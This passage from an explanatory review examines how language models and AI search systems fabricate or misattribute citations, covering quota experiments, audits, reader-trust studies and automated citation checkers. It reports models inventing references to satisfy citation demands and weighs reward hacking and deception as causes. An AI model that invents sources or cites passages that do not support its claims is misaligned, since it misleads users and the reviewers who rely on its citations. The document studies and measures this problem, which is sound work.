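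The rate for the three base models, which had not gone through post-training, fell instead, from 9.0% to 0.8%, because they mostly stopped citing anything. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The increase among post-trained models hardly changed in the larger set.

Much of the effect came from the number of citations, since an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one. Across all twelve checkpoints, about two-thirds of answers contained a citation whether or not the prompt asked for them, but asking raised the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. In the set of fifteen checkpoints, accounting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models from 6.75 to 2.28. When the prompt allowed the model to abstain, only 31.9%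 of answers contained a citation.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages. A language model classified most of the references, and about 80% of those it classified as fabricated matched Naboulsi's own labels, which no second person checked. The originally registered analysis, which accepted every database-confirmed reference without review, gave a smaller rise, from 32% to 57%.

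Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, required references in every prompt and made those references harder to supply. They gave 144 academic questions to Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B under five sets of instructions, without retrieval. The prompts requested exactly five references, or exactly eight for survey-style answers. The 2,880 runs produced 17,443 citations, which software compared with two scholarly databases.

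When the prompt restricted references to a recent range of years, GPT-4o still supplied an average of 5.00 references per answer, but the share that the software could verify fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. For Claude Sonnet, that share fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. Almost all the references had dates within the permitted range, so the models met the visible requirements without having the sources. The unverified share overstates the share that was invented, because the software could not classify many references. A hand check of 35 unclassified references found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real.

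A larger quota did not always reduce the share of references that could be verified. In the survey condition, which requested eight references, Claude Sonnet's verified share rose to 47.5%, while Qwen's fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. The survey prompt also changed the kind of answer, so these changes can't be attributed to the number of references alone. The experiment is evidence that models keep filling a quota when they run out of real sources, but it had no prompt without a quota, so it does not measure how many references they would have invented without one.

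The third experiment, from *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), compared a strict quota with permission to abstain. One prompt asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, for exactly three DOIs (the permanent identifiers of academic papers) and forbade it to express uncertainty. Another allowed up to three DOIs or a plain statement of uncertainty. The experiment used only 20 questions for each combination of prompt and reasoning level.

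Under the strict prompt, the model gave three valid-looking DOIs without hedging in 35% of cases at medium reasoning effort and 25% at high. Many other answers hedged or contained no DOI. Under the lenient prompt, nearly 75% of answers contained no DOI and expressed uncertainty. Requiring a set number of citations therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will supply them, although allowing the model to abstain made it do so more often. Ahmed and colleagues checked the format of the DOIs but not whether the papers existed. The strict prompt also sounded more like an exam than the lenient one, which may have affected the answers.

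### Do these results apply to retrieved passages?

None of the three experiments put passages in the prompt, so the models could meet a demand for citations only by recalling a reference or inventing one. In a RAG system that cites by passage number, the model can instead choose a real passage, so the same demand would tend to produce false attributions rather than fabricated references. Naboulsi's results do not show whether this happens. The study had a category for real works cited for claims they do not support, but the judge never used it, so its recorded rate was zero.

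A model's willingness to supply more citations on request probably carries over to retrieval-augmented generation, since it doesn't depend on where the sources come from, but the size of the effect may differ. Good retrieval could reduce it by supplying evidence for many of the claims and letting the model compare a claim with the passages before citing one. But citing an irrelevant passage takes less effort than inventing a reference, and the passage may share wording with the claim.

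Requiring a citation for every statement can produce many citations that don't support their statements, as one result from Gao and colleagues shows. ChatGPT answered from memory, and software then attached the best-matching of 100 retrieved passages to every statement. The checker accepted only 26.7% of the citations on ASQA and 15.4% on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. When the model instead wrote from five passages and cited them itself, the checker accepted 72.5% and 50.0%. The answers from memory were nearly as accurate on ASQA, so most of the difference was in the citations. But compulsory citation may not explain the whole gap, because the model that answered from memory also wrote without seeing any passages. Gao and colleagues did not test a version in which the software could leave a statement uncited.

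However, the model that van Dort and Heuss examined produced some spurious citations even though its prompt allowed uncited answers. Removing a citation requirement would therefore not eliminate false attributions.

A direct test would keep the questions and passages fixed, include questions that the passages cannot answer, and vary only the instruction to cite. Naboulsi proposes repeating the study with retrieval as future work, and no such result seems to be available yet. The test would need to count unsupported claims that carry a citation separately from those that don't, because a model that isn't told to cite might give the same unsupported advice without a citation. The instruction would be a more serious problem if it changed what the model claims than if it only changed which claims carry citations.

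### Reward hacking, deception or pattern completion?

Reward hacking means that a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to represent. The number of citations is meant to represent how well sourced an answer is, and counting citations takes much less work than checking them. To test whether such a measure would favour fabrication, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations and the plausibility of author names, without any information about whether the sources existed. Given pairs of answers from a family of models outside its training data, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 85.8% of cases. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, with nearly all the pairs tied, which suggests that a reward based on such features would favour answers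 with more citations.

That makes reward hacking a possible explanation but doesn't establish it, because the experiment did not vary the reward during training. Two results also fit the explanation poorly. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions about obscure sources, where the incentive to invent a reference should be strongest, but it did not. Most of the rise also appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and before any training on preferences or rewards. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the prompt's effect equally well, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply sources on request whether or not it has them.

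Deception is a stronger charge because it would require the model to distinguish sources that support its claims from those that don't, and to present the latter as support. Naboulsi tested whether an eight-billion-parameter model's activations contain information about which references are fabricated. A simple classifier trained on the activations separated fabricated from real references with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained to recognise true and false statements in general scored 0.434 on the same task, no better than chance. The activations therefore contain some signal that accompanies fabrication, but it may only reflect an unfamiliar title. It isn't evidence that the model knows a reference is false or intends to mislead.

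The explanation that needs the fewest assumptions is pattern completion, in which the model places a citation where its training text and the prompt make one likely. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026) found signs of this. Ando and Harada asked 402 people and 11 models which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation. People chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged "citation needed" in 58.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for Llama 70B, 70.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 68.6% for GPT-5. Ando and Harada attribute the models' higher rates to the frequency of such tags in training data.

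Models also chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. People chose them in 61.9% of cases and Mistral Small in 48.0%, although GPT-5 and Claude came within one percentage point of the human rate. All 11 models chose sentences with personal names less often than people did. Because each comparison forced a choice between two sentences, the experiment measures where models would place citations, not how many they would add. It shows that models over-cite certain kinds of sentence, but they may still cite too little elsewhere.

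Pattern completion and reward hacking can both contribute to the same citation. A reward that favours numerous citations during training could teach the model a pattern that it then follows when it writes. To separate the effect of the reward from that of imitation, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same data with different rewards, for instance with and without the penalty for a missing citation, and compare what the copies cite when the passages contain no evidence.

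## How often do citations fail, and do readers notice?

In audits from 2025 and 2026, roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the citations from leading AI search and research systems did not support the claims attached to them. The links usually worked and led to pages on the right subject, so readers had to read the pages to find the errors. Few readers seem to check citations. In an experiment on trust, participants hovered over a citation to see its address in only about one in ten answers.

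### Audits from 2023 to 2026

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 questions to each engine in February and March 2023, and 34 trained annotators compared the sentences with the cited pages. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. YouChat often cited nothing, so only 11.1% of its sentences had full support. Bing Chat had the highest share of citations that supported their sentence, at 89.5%, partly because it copied or closely paraphrased its sources, even when they had little to do with the question. The models behind these engines are now several generations old.

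*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran 303 questions through nine public search and deep research systems in August 2025, with GPT-5 as the judge. The source supported the statement for 79.1% of citations from GPT-5's deep research mode, 72.3% from YouChat's, 62.1% from Copilot's and 58.0% from Perplexity's. Gemini's figure is 50.3% in the paper's results table but 40.3% in its text. GPT-5 with ordinary web search did worst, at 31.4%.

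The judge also compared each statement with every source the system had listed, whether or not the statement cited it. Systems often retrieved and listed a page that contained the evidence but cited an irrelevant one instead. Some other results are hard to interpret, such as those for Perplexity's deep research mode. Its listed sources failed to support 97.5% of relevant statements, although 58.0% of its citations were accurate. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

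In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim. They gave 14 models web search and research questions from a set of 130. The instructions required a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. Software tested the links, and a language model judged the pages, failing any claim that the page contradicted, did not contain or left uncertain. The table gives the results for six of the 14 models.

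| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

By these figures, at least 46% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right topic that did not support the claim, like the passage about drug B in the running example. The true share may be lower. For the topic check, the judge read only 5,000 characters of each page. The description of the support check mentions no such limit, but if the same one applied, the judge would have marked claims as unsupported when their evidence came later in the page. Models released since then may also do better.

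More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for two of the models. The share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links still opened and led to pages on the right topic. They attribute the decline to information overload, which would fit Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents made far more mistakes when they combined several documents. But a model that searches longer may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

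### Dead and invented links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. Between 3% and 13% of addresses were counted as invented, meaning that the page was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. Gemini's deep research agent had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. The paper calls its rates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented, which raises the estimate.

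The same paper describes urlhealth, a tool that lets a model test its own links and replace the broken ones. All three models that used it reduced their dead links to below 1%. The tool doesn't compare the page with the claim, so it can't detect false attribution.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The audits differ in what they count as a failure, so their results are not points on one scale.

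| Audit | Systems | Unit | Judge | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, early 2023 | Sentence | People | 48.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same four | Citation | People | 25.5% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Nine search and research systems, August 2025 | Citation | GPT-5 | 21% to 69% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models with web search, 2026 | Claim paired with a citation | Language model | 23% to 76% |
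| Hirsch and colleagues | Orchestrators of three research systems, 2026 | Sentence | GPT-5 mini | 17% to 93% |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | Ten models and agents, 2026 | Web address | Software | 5% to 18% |

A single invented answer shows how much the unit matters. Suppose the answer has ten sentences. Four have no citation. Another four have one citation each, which supports them. The remaining two have two citations each, one that supports the sentence and one that doesn't. All eight links work. The failure rate of this answer is:

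- 0% of web addresses;
- 25% of citations (2 of 8);
- 40% of sentences (4 of 10), because uncited sentences count as unsupported.

Onweller and colleagues would get another figure, because their software also applies a citation to any uncited sentences just before it. If each of the four uncited sentences comes just before a cited one, and the cited source does not support the uncited sentence, then six of the 12 pairs of claims and citations fail, or 50%.

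Hirsch and colleagues judged each sentence only against the orchestrator's input, so a mistake the orchestrator accurately repeated from another agent did not count as a failure.

Measured failure rates also depend on the questions asked. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, citations fully supported 63.4% of sentences in answers to factual questions with short answers, but only 44.3% in answers to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. More than half of the questions in *DeepTRACE* were about contested issues, which may have lowered the scores of the systems it tested. *DeepTRACE* also excluded the roughly 15% of pages that its software could not read, whereas Onweller and colleagues counted unreachable pages as failed links. Systems can also score better by declining hard questions, because an unanswered question has no citations to score. NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the questions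 in the 2023 audit.

The audits also differ in who judges whether a citation supports its claim. *DeepTRACE* used GPT-5, whose decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. Comparing systems within one audit is therefore safer than comparing them across audits, and the figures don't show whether citations have become better or worse since 2023.

### Do readers notice?

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in March 2024 with 303 people from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups received citations from a web search for the text of the answer, and others received random citations from the search results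 for other people's questions. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address.

Citations raised the average trust rating from 7.73 with none to 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After controlling for demographic factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations added 0.39 points and that making them random reduced this gain by 0.27, leaving random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of none. This small difference is weak support for the abstract's claim that even random citations increased trust. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

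Trust was 0.27 points lower when citations were random, but chance differences between the groups are a more likely explanation for most of this drop than readers noticing the problem. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and without hovering they could not tell a random citation from a relevant one. If noticing explained the whole drop, ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points in the answers that participants checked. But the answers with random citations that they checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations.

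Of the participants who saw citations, 42.1% checked at least one during the session. The share was 58% among those who saw five per answer and 25% among those who saw one. Participants who checked tended to trust the answer less, but checking may not have been the cause. Participants chose whether to check, so those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so. Trust also didn't fall significantly on the questions after someone had checked a random citation.

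Hovering over a citation is also a weaker check than opening the source, because it shows only the web address. Ding and colleagues did not measure how many participants opened and read a page. In ordinary use, people may check more often when a decision depends on the answer.

Readers who don't check an answer's citations have little basis for judging them. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, annotators rated how helpful each answer seemed before they examined its citations, and these ratings were no guide to citation quality. Bing Chat had the most precise citations but the lowest helpfulness rating (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the least precise citations and the highest rating (4.62). The audit covered only four engines, which is too few to establish a general rule.

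### Models as readers

Models read citations too, for instance when one agent in a research system works from another's notes. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how citations affect a model's response to a claim. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, combines true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation gives an author, a venue and a year but no text from the source, so the model has no evidence to examine. The study covered seven models, four of them on a subset of 15,000 prompts, and a language model judged the responses.

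The table compares responses to claims with a fabricated citation and responses to claims without one.

| Model | Change in error rate on true claims (percentage points) | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | More |
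| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | About the same |

Khurana and colleagues interpret the results as deference to authority. This fits the models that accepted more false claims when a citation accompanied them. It fits Llama, GPT and Claude less well, because they made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as if the citation had made them more likely to reject any claim. Some skepticism would be reasonable, since half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. Even the "real" citations for general knowledge claims came from papers in other fields, so they did not support the claims either.

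The paper also overstates one result by describing true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of those claims but on 42.2% of false claims with no citation. Still, a citation with no readable evidence behind it changed how models responded to a claim, while the prestige of the venue made almost no difference.

### How many citations should an auditor check?

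Since readers rarely check, finding false attributions may depend on an auditor who does. If a share p of citations is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false citation is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of citations are false, the chance that 20 randomly chosen citations are all sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A reader who checks 20 therefore has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false citation.

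| Share of citations that are false | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 25% | 99.7% | 11 |

Finding no errors in a small sample of citations doesn't show that errors are rare. If 20 checks find none, the true error rate could still be about 14%, because a sample of that size would miss errors at that rate about one time in 20. Measuring the rate takes more checks than finding a single error. An auditor needs about 290 to estimate a rate near 25% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

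The formula applies when the auditor draws citations at random from a large collection. Suppose instead that half the citations are false in one report in ten, and that all the other reports are sound. The overall error rate is still 5%, but an auditor who checks 20 citations from a single report has only about a 10% chance of finding an error, because nine reports in ten have none. Checking one citation from each of 20 reports brings the chance back to 64%.

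It also assumes that the auditor recognises every false citation. If each check catches a false citation with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes:

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 5% of citations are false, an auditor who skims the cited pages and catches half of the false citations they check has a 40% chance of finding at least one in 20 checks, and needs 119 checks for a 95% chance. An auditor who confirms only that each source exists will never find a false attribution, however many citations they check, because the sources are real.

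## Can a checker catch a false attribution by reading the passage?

Automatic checkers can catch many false attributions by comparing each claim with the passage it cites. In a test on real output from a Chinese RAG system, GPT-4o caught about 72% of unsupported citations and wrongly rejected about 4% of sound ones. But sound citations far outnumbered false ones in that system, so around a third of the citations it flagged would have been sound. Checkers do worse when a claim depends on several passages, and their verdicts differ from human ones mainly when a passage supports only part of a claim.

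### The steps of a check

A checker needs the question, the answer and the cited passages. It works in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "Drug A is safe in heart failure, but halve the dose in kidney disease" contains two.
2. Restore the context that each claim has lost. "Halve the dose" becomes "Doctors should halve the dose of drug A in patients with kidney disease".
3. Fetch the passage that the claim cites, or all of them if it cites several.
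4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.
5. Combine the judgements into a score for the answer or a list of citations for someone to review.

A mistake in an early step can hide a false attribution. If step 2 leaves out drug A and produces "Halve the dose in kidney disease", passage 2 arguably supports the claim, so the checker will pass it. A pass also doesn't show that the claim came from the passage, because the model may have produced it from memory.

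### Why the wrong drug can pass

The crudest check for support counts the words that the claim and the passage share. Suppose the claim is "Halve the dose of drug A in kidney disease" and passage 2 reads "Halve the dose of drug B in kidney disease". Passage 2 contains eight of the claim's nine words. The correct evidence from the earlier example, "Patients with renal impairment should receive 50% of the usual amount of drug A", contains only four, so the check scores the wrong passage higher. Topical similarity has the same weakness, which is why the earlier similarity search ranked passage 2 first.

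An explicit check compares the parts of the claim one at a time and requires all of them to match:

| Part | Claim | Passage 2 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Drug A | Drug B | No |
| Patients | Kidney disease | Kidney disease | Yes |
| Advice | Halve the dose | Halve the dose | Yes |

The citation fails because of the drug. But this check has to compare meanings. If it compared only wording, it would also reject the correct evidence, which uses "renal impairment" where the claim uses "kidney disease".

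*CITECHECK* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of citations from a Chinese RAG system, includes a real case of this error. The system's output stated that an image becomes incomplete if part of a hologram is missing, but the cited document made that point about ordinary photographs.

### The standard and its automation

The "according to" test that Buchmann and Gurevych use comes from the "attributable to identified sources" standard, which Rashkin and co-authors proposed. The checker compares a claim only with the cited passage, so even a correct dose for drug A fails if the passage doesn't contain it.

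Entailment models automate this judgement. They estimate the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the citation passes if the probability of entailment is high enough. ALCE uses one such model, TRUE, as its checker.

A general language model can instead check the claim against the passage, following written instructions. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. In the prompt, they suggested asking whether the statement would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it. GPT-4o then had to choose between full, partial and no support, without giving reasons.

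### How well do checkers do?

Xu and colleagues collected answers to 11,307 questions, and professional annotators judged whether the cited documents supported each sampled statement. About 9% of the statements were unsupported. The test set has 500 supported and 500 unsupported citations, all unmodified output from the RAG system. GPT-4o correctly classified 96.2% of the supported citations and 71.6% of the unsupported ones. DeepSeek-v3 correctly classified 99.4% and 39.4%, so it approved most of the false attributions.

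Small models did better after training on the task. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o alter supporting documents so that they no longer supported their statements, and annotators checked the results. After training on 9,796 examples, half of them altered in this way, Llama-3.1-8B reached 90.6% accuracy on the test set, compared with 83.9% for GPT-4o. However, Xu and colleagues tested the trained models only on citations from the same RAG system that produced the training citations.

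The largest comparison with human judgement comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports. In 2024, NIST's assessors judged answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics, checking only the first passage that each sentence cited. For 22 of the topics, they judged 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same label as the assessor in 56% of cases.

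GPT-4o chose "no support" much less often than the assessors did, 1,211 times compared with 2,338. Based on the percentages that Thakur and colleagues report, GPT-4o labelled about 920 of the assessors' 2,338 rejections "no support", about 1,020 "partial support" and about 400 "full support". A reviewer who read only the citations that GPT-4o labelled "no support" would have seen about 40% of those the assessors rejected. Reading the "partial support" citations too would have raised this to 83%, but would have meant reading more than half of all the pairs.

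On the other 14 topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The increase is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right more often, because seeing a label can influence an assessor's choice.

In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weights model, as the judge. It ranked the systems much as the human assessors did but gave nearly all of them higher scores. One system scored 0.41 for citation precision with the assessors and 0.68 with the model. A judge like this is useful for comparing systems, but it would overstate how many citations are sound.

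The 2026 results for newer models give no reason to think the problem has gone away. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 claim-citation pairs from a long report with planted errors. Six models proposed the labels, and a human reviewer checked all of them and settled the cases where the models disagreed. Two of the eight judges were among those six models, which may have helped their scores.

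The test scored relevance and support separately. For example, one report said that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The source is relevant but contradicts the claim. The judges' F1 scores for recognising citations that support the claim ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about 50 times as much per decision. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the test doesn't establish which judge was best.

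F1 is easy to misread here because it depends on the share of citations that are sound. The best F1 for relevance was 0.908, but a judge that passed everything would have scored 0.885, because 79.3% of the sources were relevant. The same judge would have scored only 0.31 on support, because 18.4% of the citations supported their claims.

Judges with the same F1 can also make different mistakes. Of the 624 citations, about 115 were sound and 509 were false. A judge that accepts 90 of the sound citations and 35 of the false ones has an F1 of 0.75, and so does a judge that accepts 75 sound and 10 false. The second judge accepts far fewer false citations but rejects more sound ones. Leung, Lumer and colleagues found that their judges differed in this way, which matters if developers use a judge's verdicts as a training reward.

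### Partial support, negation and numbers

When a citation only partly supports a claim, the result depends on how the checker combines its judgements. TREC scores a citation 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partly supporting citation and one with no citation. Under TREC, the answer's precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. ALCE gives no credit for partial support, so the same answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.33.

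Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose partial support, which earns half credit, when the passage had a similar theme but supported no part of the sentence. It could also overlook information at the end of a sentence and confuse related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists". A checker could make the first of these errors with passage 2 in the drug A example, because everything in it except the drug fits the claim.

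Counting shared words does not detect negation. The passage "There is no need to halve the dose of drug A in kidney disease" contains all nine words of the claim "Halve the dose of drug A in kidney disease" but contradicts it. Entailment models can tell whether a passage contradicts a claim or is irrelevant to it, which helps a reviewer because a contradicted claim is probably more urgent than one that lacks evidence.

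A small change to a number in a passage can reverse whether the passage supports a claim. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) gives the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases, which supports the claim, while a nearly identical version gives 40,627, which refutes it. Ordinary software can compare two numbers reliably, but the checker must first work out what each number counts and what "fewer than" requires.

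### Several passages and long documents

A checker that reads one passage at a time can reject citations that support an answer only when read together. In the earlier Kinshasa example, neither document supports the whole answer by itself. Thakur and colleagues still gave GPT-4o one passage at a time, partly because it seemed to perform better that way in informal trials.

Reading passages together doesn't solve the problem if the checker cannot combine them. Buchmann and Gurevych cite work by Hu and colleagues (2025) in which the accuracy of automatic checkers fell to about 50% in complex cases. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore built CiteControl, a benchmark of questions whose supporting documents are known in advance, so citations can be scored without a checker.

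CiteControl measures how well models cite, but its results are also relevant to checkers because both tasks require recognising evidence. Each question comes with about 20 documents, and the main score is the share of the needed documents that a model cites when its answer is correct. When one document was enough to answer the question, models with at least three billion parameters scored above 95%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require a chain of two to four facts, the best model scored 75.6%. Models most often cited the document containing the answer and left out the documents that led to it.

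The benchmark also measures how well word matching finds evidence. Given both the question and the correct answer to search with, BM25 found 96.3% of the evidence when the answer appeared word for word in a document, but only 62.6% for yes-or-no questions.

When a citation points to a long document, the checker must first find the part that might support the claim, and it can miss that part if it reads only the opening pages. The passages in the 2024 TREC test were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, but a citation may point to a whole book or court judgment without a page number. Schreieder and colleagues found that only 12% of studies cite individual sentences.

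Checking every chunk of a document gives the checker more chances to wrongly accept one. Suppose it wrongly accepts 2% of irrelevant chunks and its errors are independent. For a document of 100 irrelevant chunks, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A system that cites an exact paragraph avoids most of this problem and makes the citation easier for readers to check.

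### What a flag means for a reviewer

Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations, of which 100 are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false citations but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The checker flags 80 false citations and 90 sound ones, so only 47% of its flags are correct, and it misses 20 false citations.

The checker is still useful because 80 of the 170 citations it flags are false, whereas 170 citations chosen at random would contain about 17 false ones. But a reviewer can't just delete every flagged citation, because most of them are sound. The reviewer may also get used to mistaken flags and begin to dismiss correct ones.

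Of the 830 citations without a flag, 97.6% are sound and 20 are false, but the reviewer can't tell this from the flags alone. Reading a random sample of them gives some idea of what the checker missed. A sample of 50 has about a 70% chance of containing at least one false citation.

The share of the checker's flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the system makes mistakes. The table shows results for the same checker on systems with different error rates.

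| False citations per 1,000 | Caught | Sound citations flagged | Flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 250 | 200 | 75 | 73% | 50 |

As a system improves, a larger share of its checker's flags will be false alarms. The general formula, with p for the share of citations that are false, d for the share of these that the checker catches and f for the share of sound citations that it wrongly flags, is:

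share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

In Xu and colleagues' results, checkers that made fewer errors of one kind made more of the other. The next table applies the rates from their development set, which were close to those on the test set, to 1,000 citations. Of these, 90 are false, the same share as in their RAG system.

| Checker | Caught, of 90 | Sound citations flagged, of 910 | Flags that are right |
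|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 36 | 7 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 82 | 76 | 52% |

Llama has the highest accuracy on a balanced test set, but in ordinary use almost half of its flags would be wrong. It is the best choice of the three if missing a false attribution is much worse than rechecking a sound citation, as is likely in medicine. A company checking millions of low-stakes answers might prefer GPT-4o.

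### Conformal evidence sets

A reviewer also needs to see the right passages. Jenkins and Cardei propose conformal evidence sets, a method that returns a set of passages that usually includes at least one supporting the claim, if one exists. It also returns a separate set of passages that may refute the claim.

The method starts with n calibration claims whose supporting passages are already known. An entailment model estimates the probability that each passage supports its claim, and the passage's score is 1 minus that probability, so a low score means strong evidence. The software records the score of the best supporting passage for each claim and sorts these n scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerated failure rate α, the cut-off is the score at position k, where:

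k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 claims and a failure rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. For a new claim, the software returns every passage that scores at or below the cut-off. The score of the new claim's best supporting passage is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so the software has at least a 90% chance of returning that passage.

This reasoning requires the new claim to be exchangeable with the calibration claims, meaning that it comes from the same mix and could have swapped places with any of them. At least one retrieved passage must also support the claim, and the entailment model must be chosen without looking at the calibration or test data. The guarantee then holds on average over claims even if the entailment model is poor, although a poor model returns larger sets.

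VitaminC pairs claims with supporting and refuting versions of Wikipedia paragraphs. On this dataset, the support sets included a supporting passage for 92.1% of eligible claims, above the target of 90%. The sets contained 3.26 passages on average, fewer than half of which supported the claim. On FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, the rate was 83.3%, below the same target. Jenkins and Cardei attribute the shortfall to differences between groups of claims, which weaken the assumption of exchangeability.

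The guarantee doesn't cover the drug A example, because no retrieved passage supports the claim. The method could return an empty set, but it could also return passage 2 if the entailment model gave that passage a low enough score. The method can fail badly when retrieval finds no supporting passage. In a small live test with 60 questions, a language model judged that 176 of the 194 claims in the answers had no supporting passage among those retrieved, and the method still labelled 54.5% of those 176 as supported. Most of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context, so the percentage may not apply to ordinary answers.

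The method also scores each passage separately, so it doesn't account for passages that are sufficient evidence only when combined. It selects passages for a reviewer to read, and the reviewer still has to decide whether they support the claim.

### Will a checker approve its own kind of mistake?

If a model cites passage 2 because it treats two drugs as interchangeable, a checker with the same weakness will accept the citation. In the base-rate example, the checker was assumed to miss 20% of false citations. If that rate was measured on another system's errors, the checker might miss far more of this model's errors. At a miss rate of 60%, for instance, it would accept 60 of the 100 false citations.

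There is some evidence that different models make similar judgements. Thakur and colleagues drew 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST assessors had disagreed, and gave them to Llama 3.1 405B with the same prompt. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On the topics that assessors had judged from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The two models come from different companies, so choosing a checker from another developer may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

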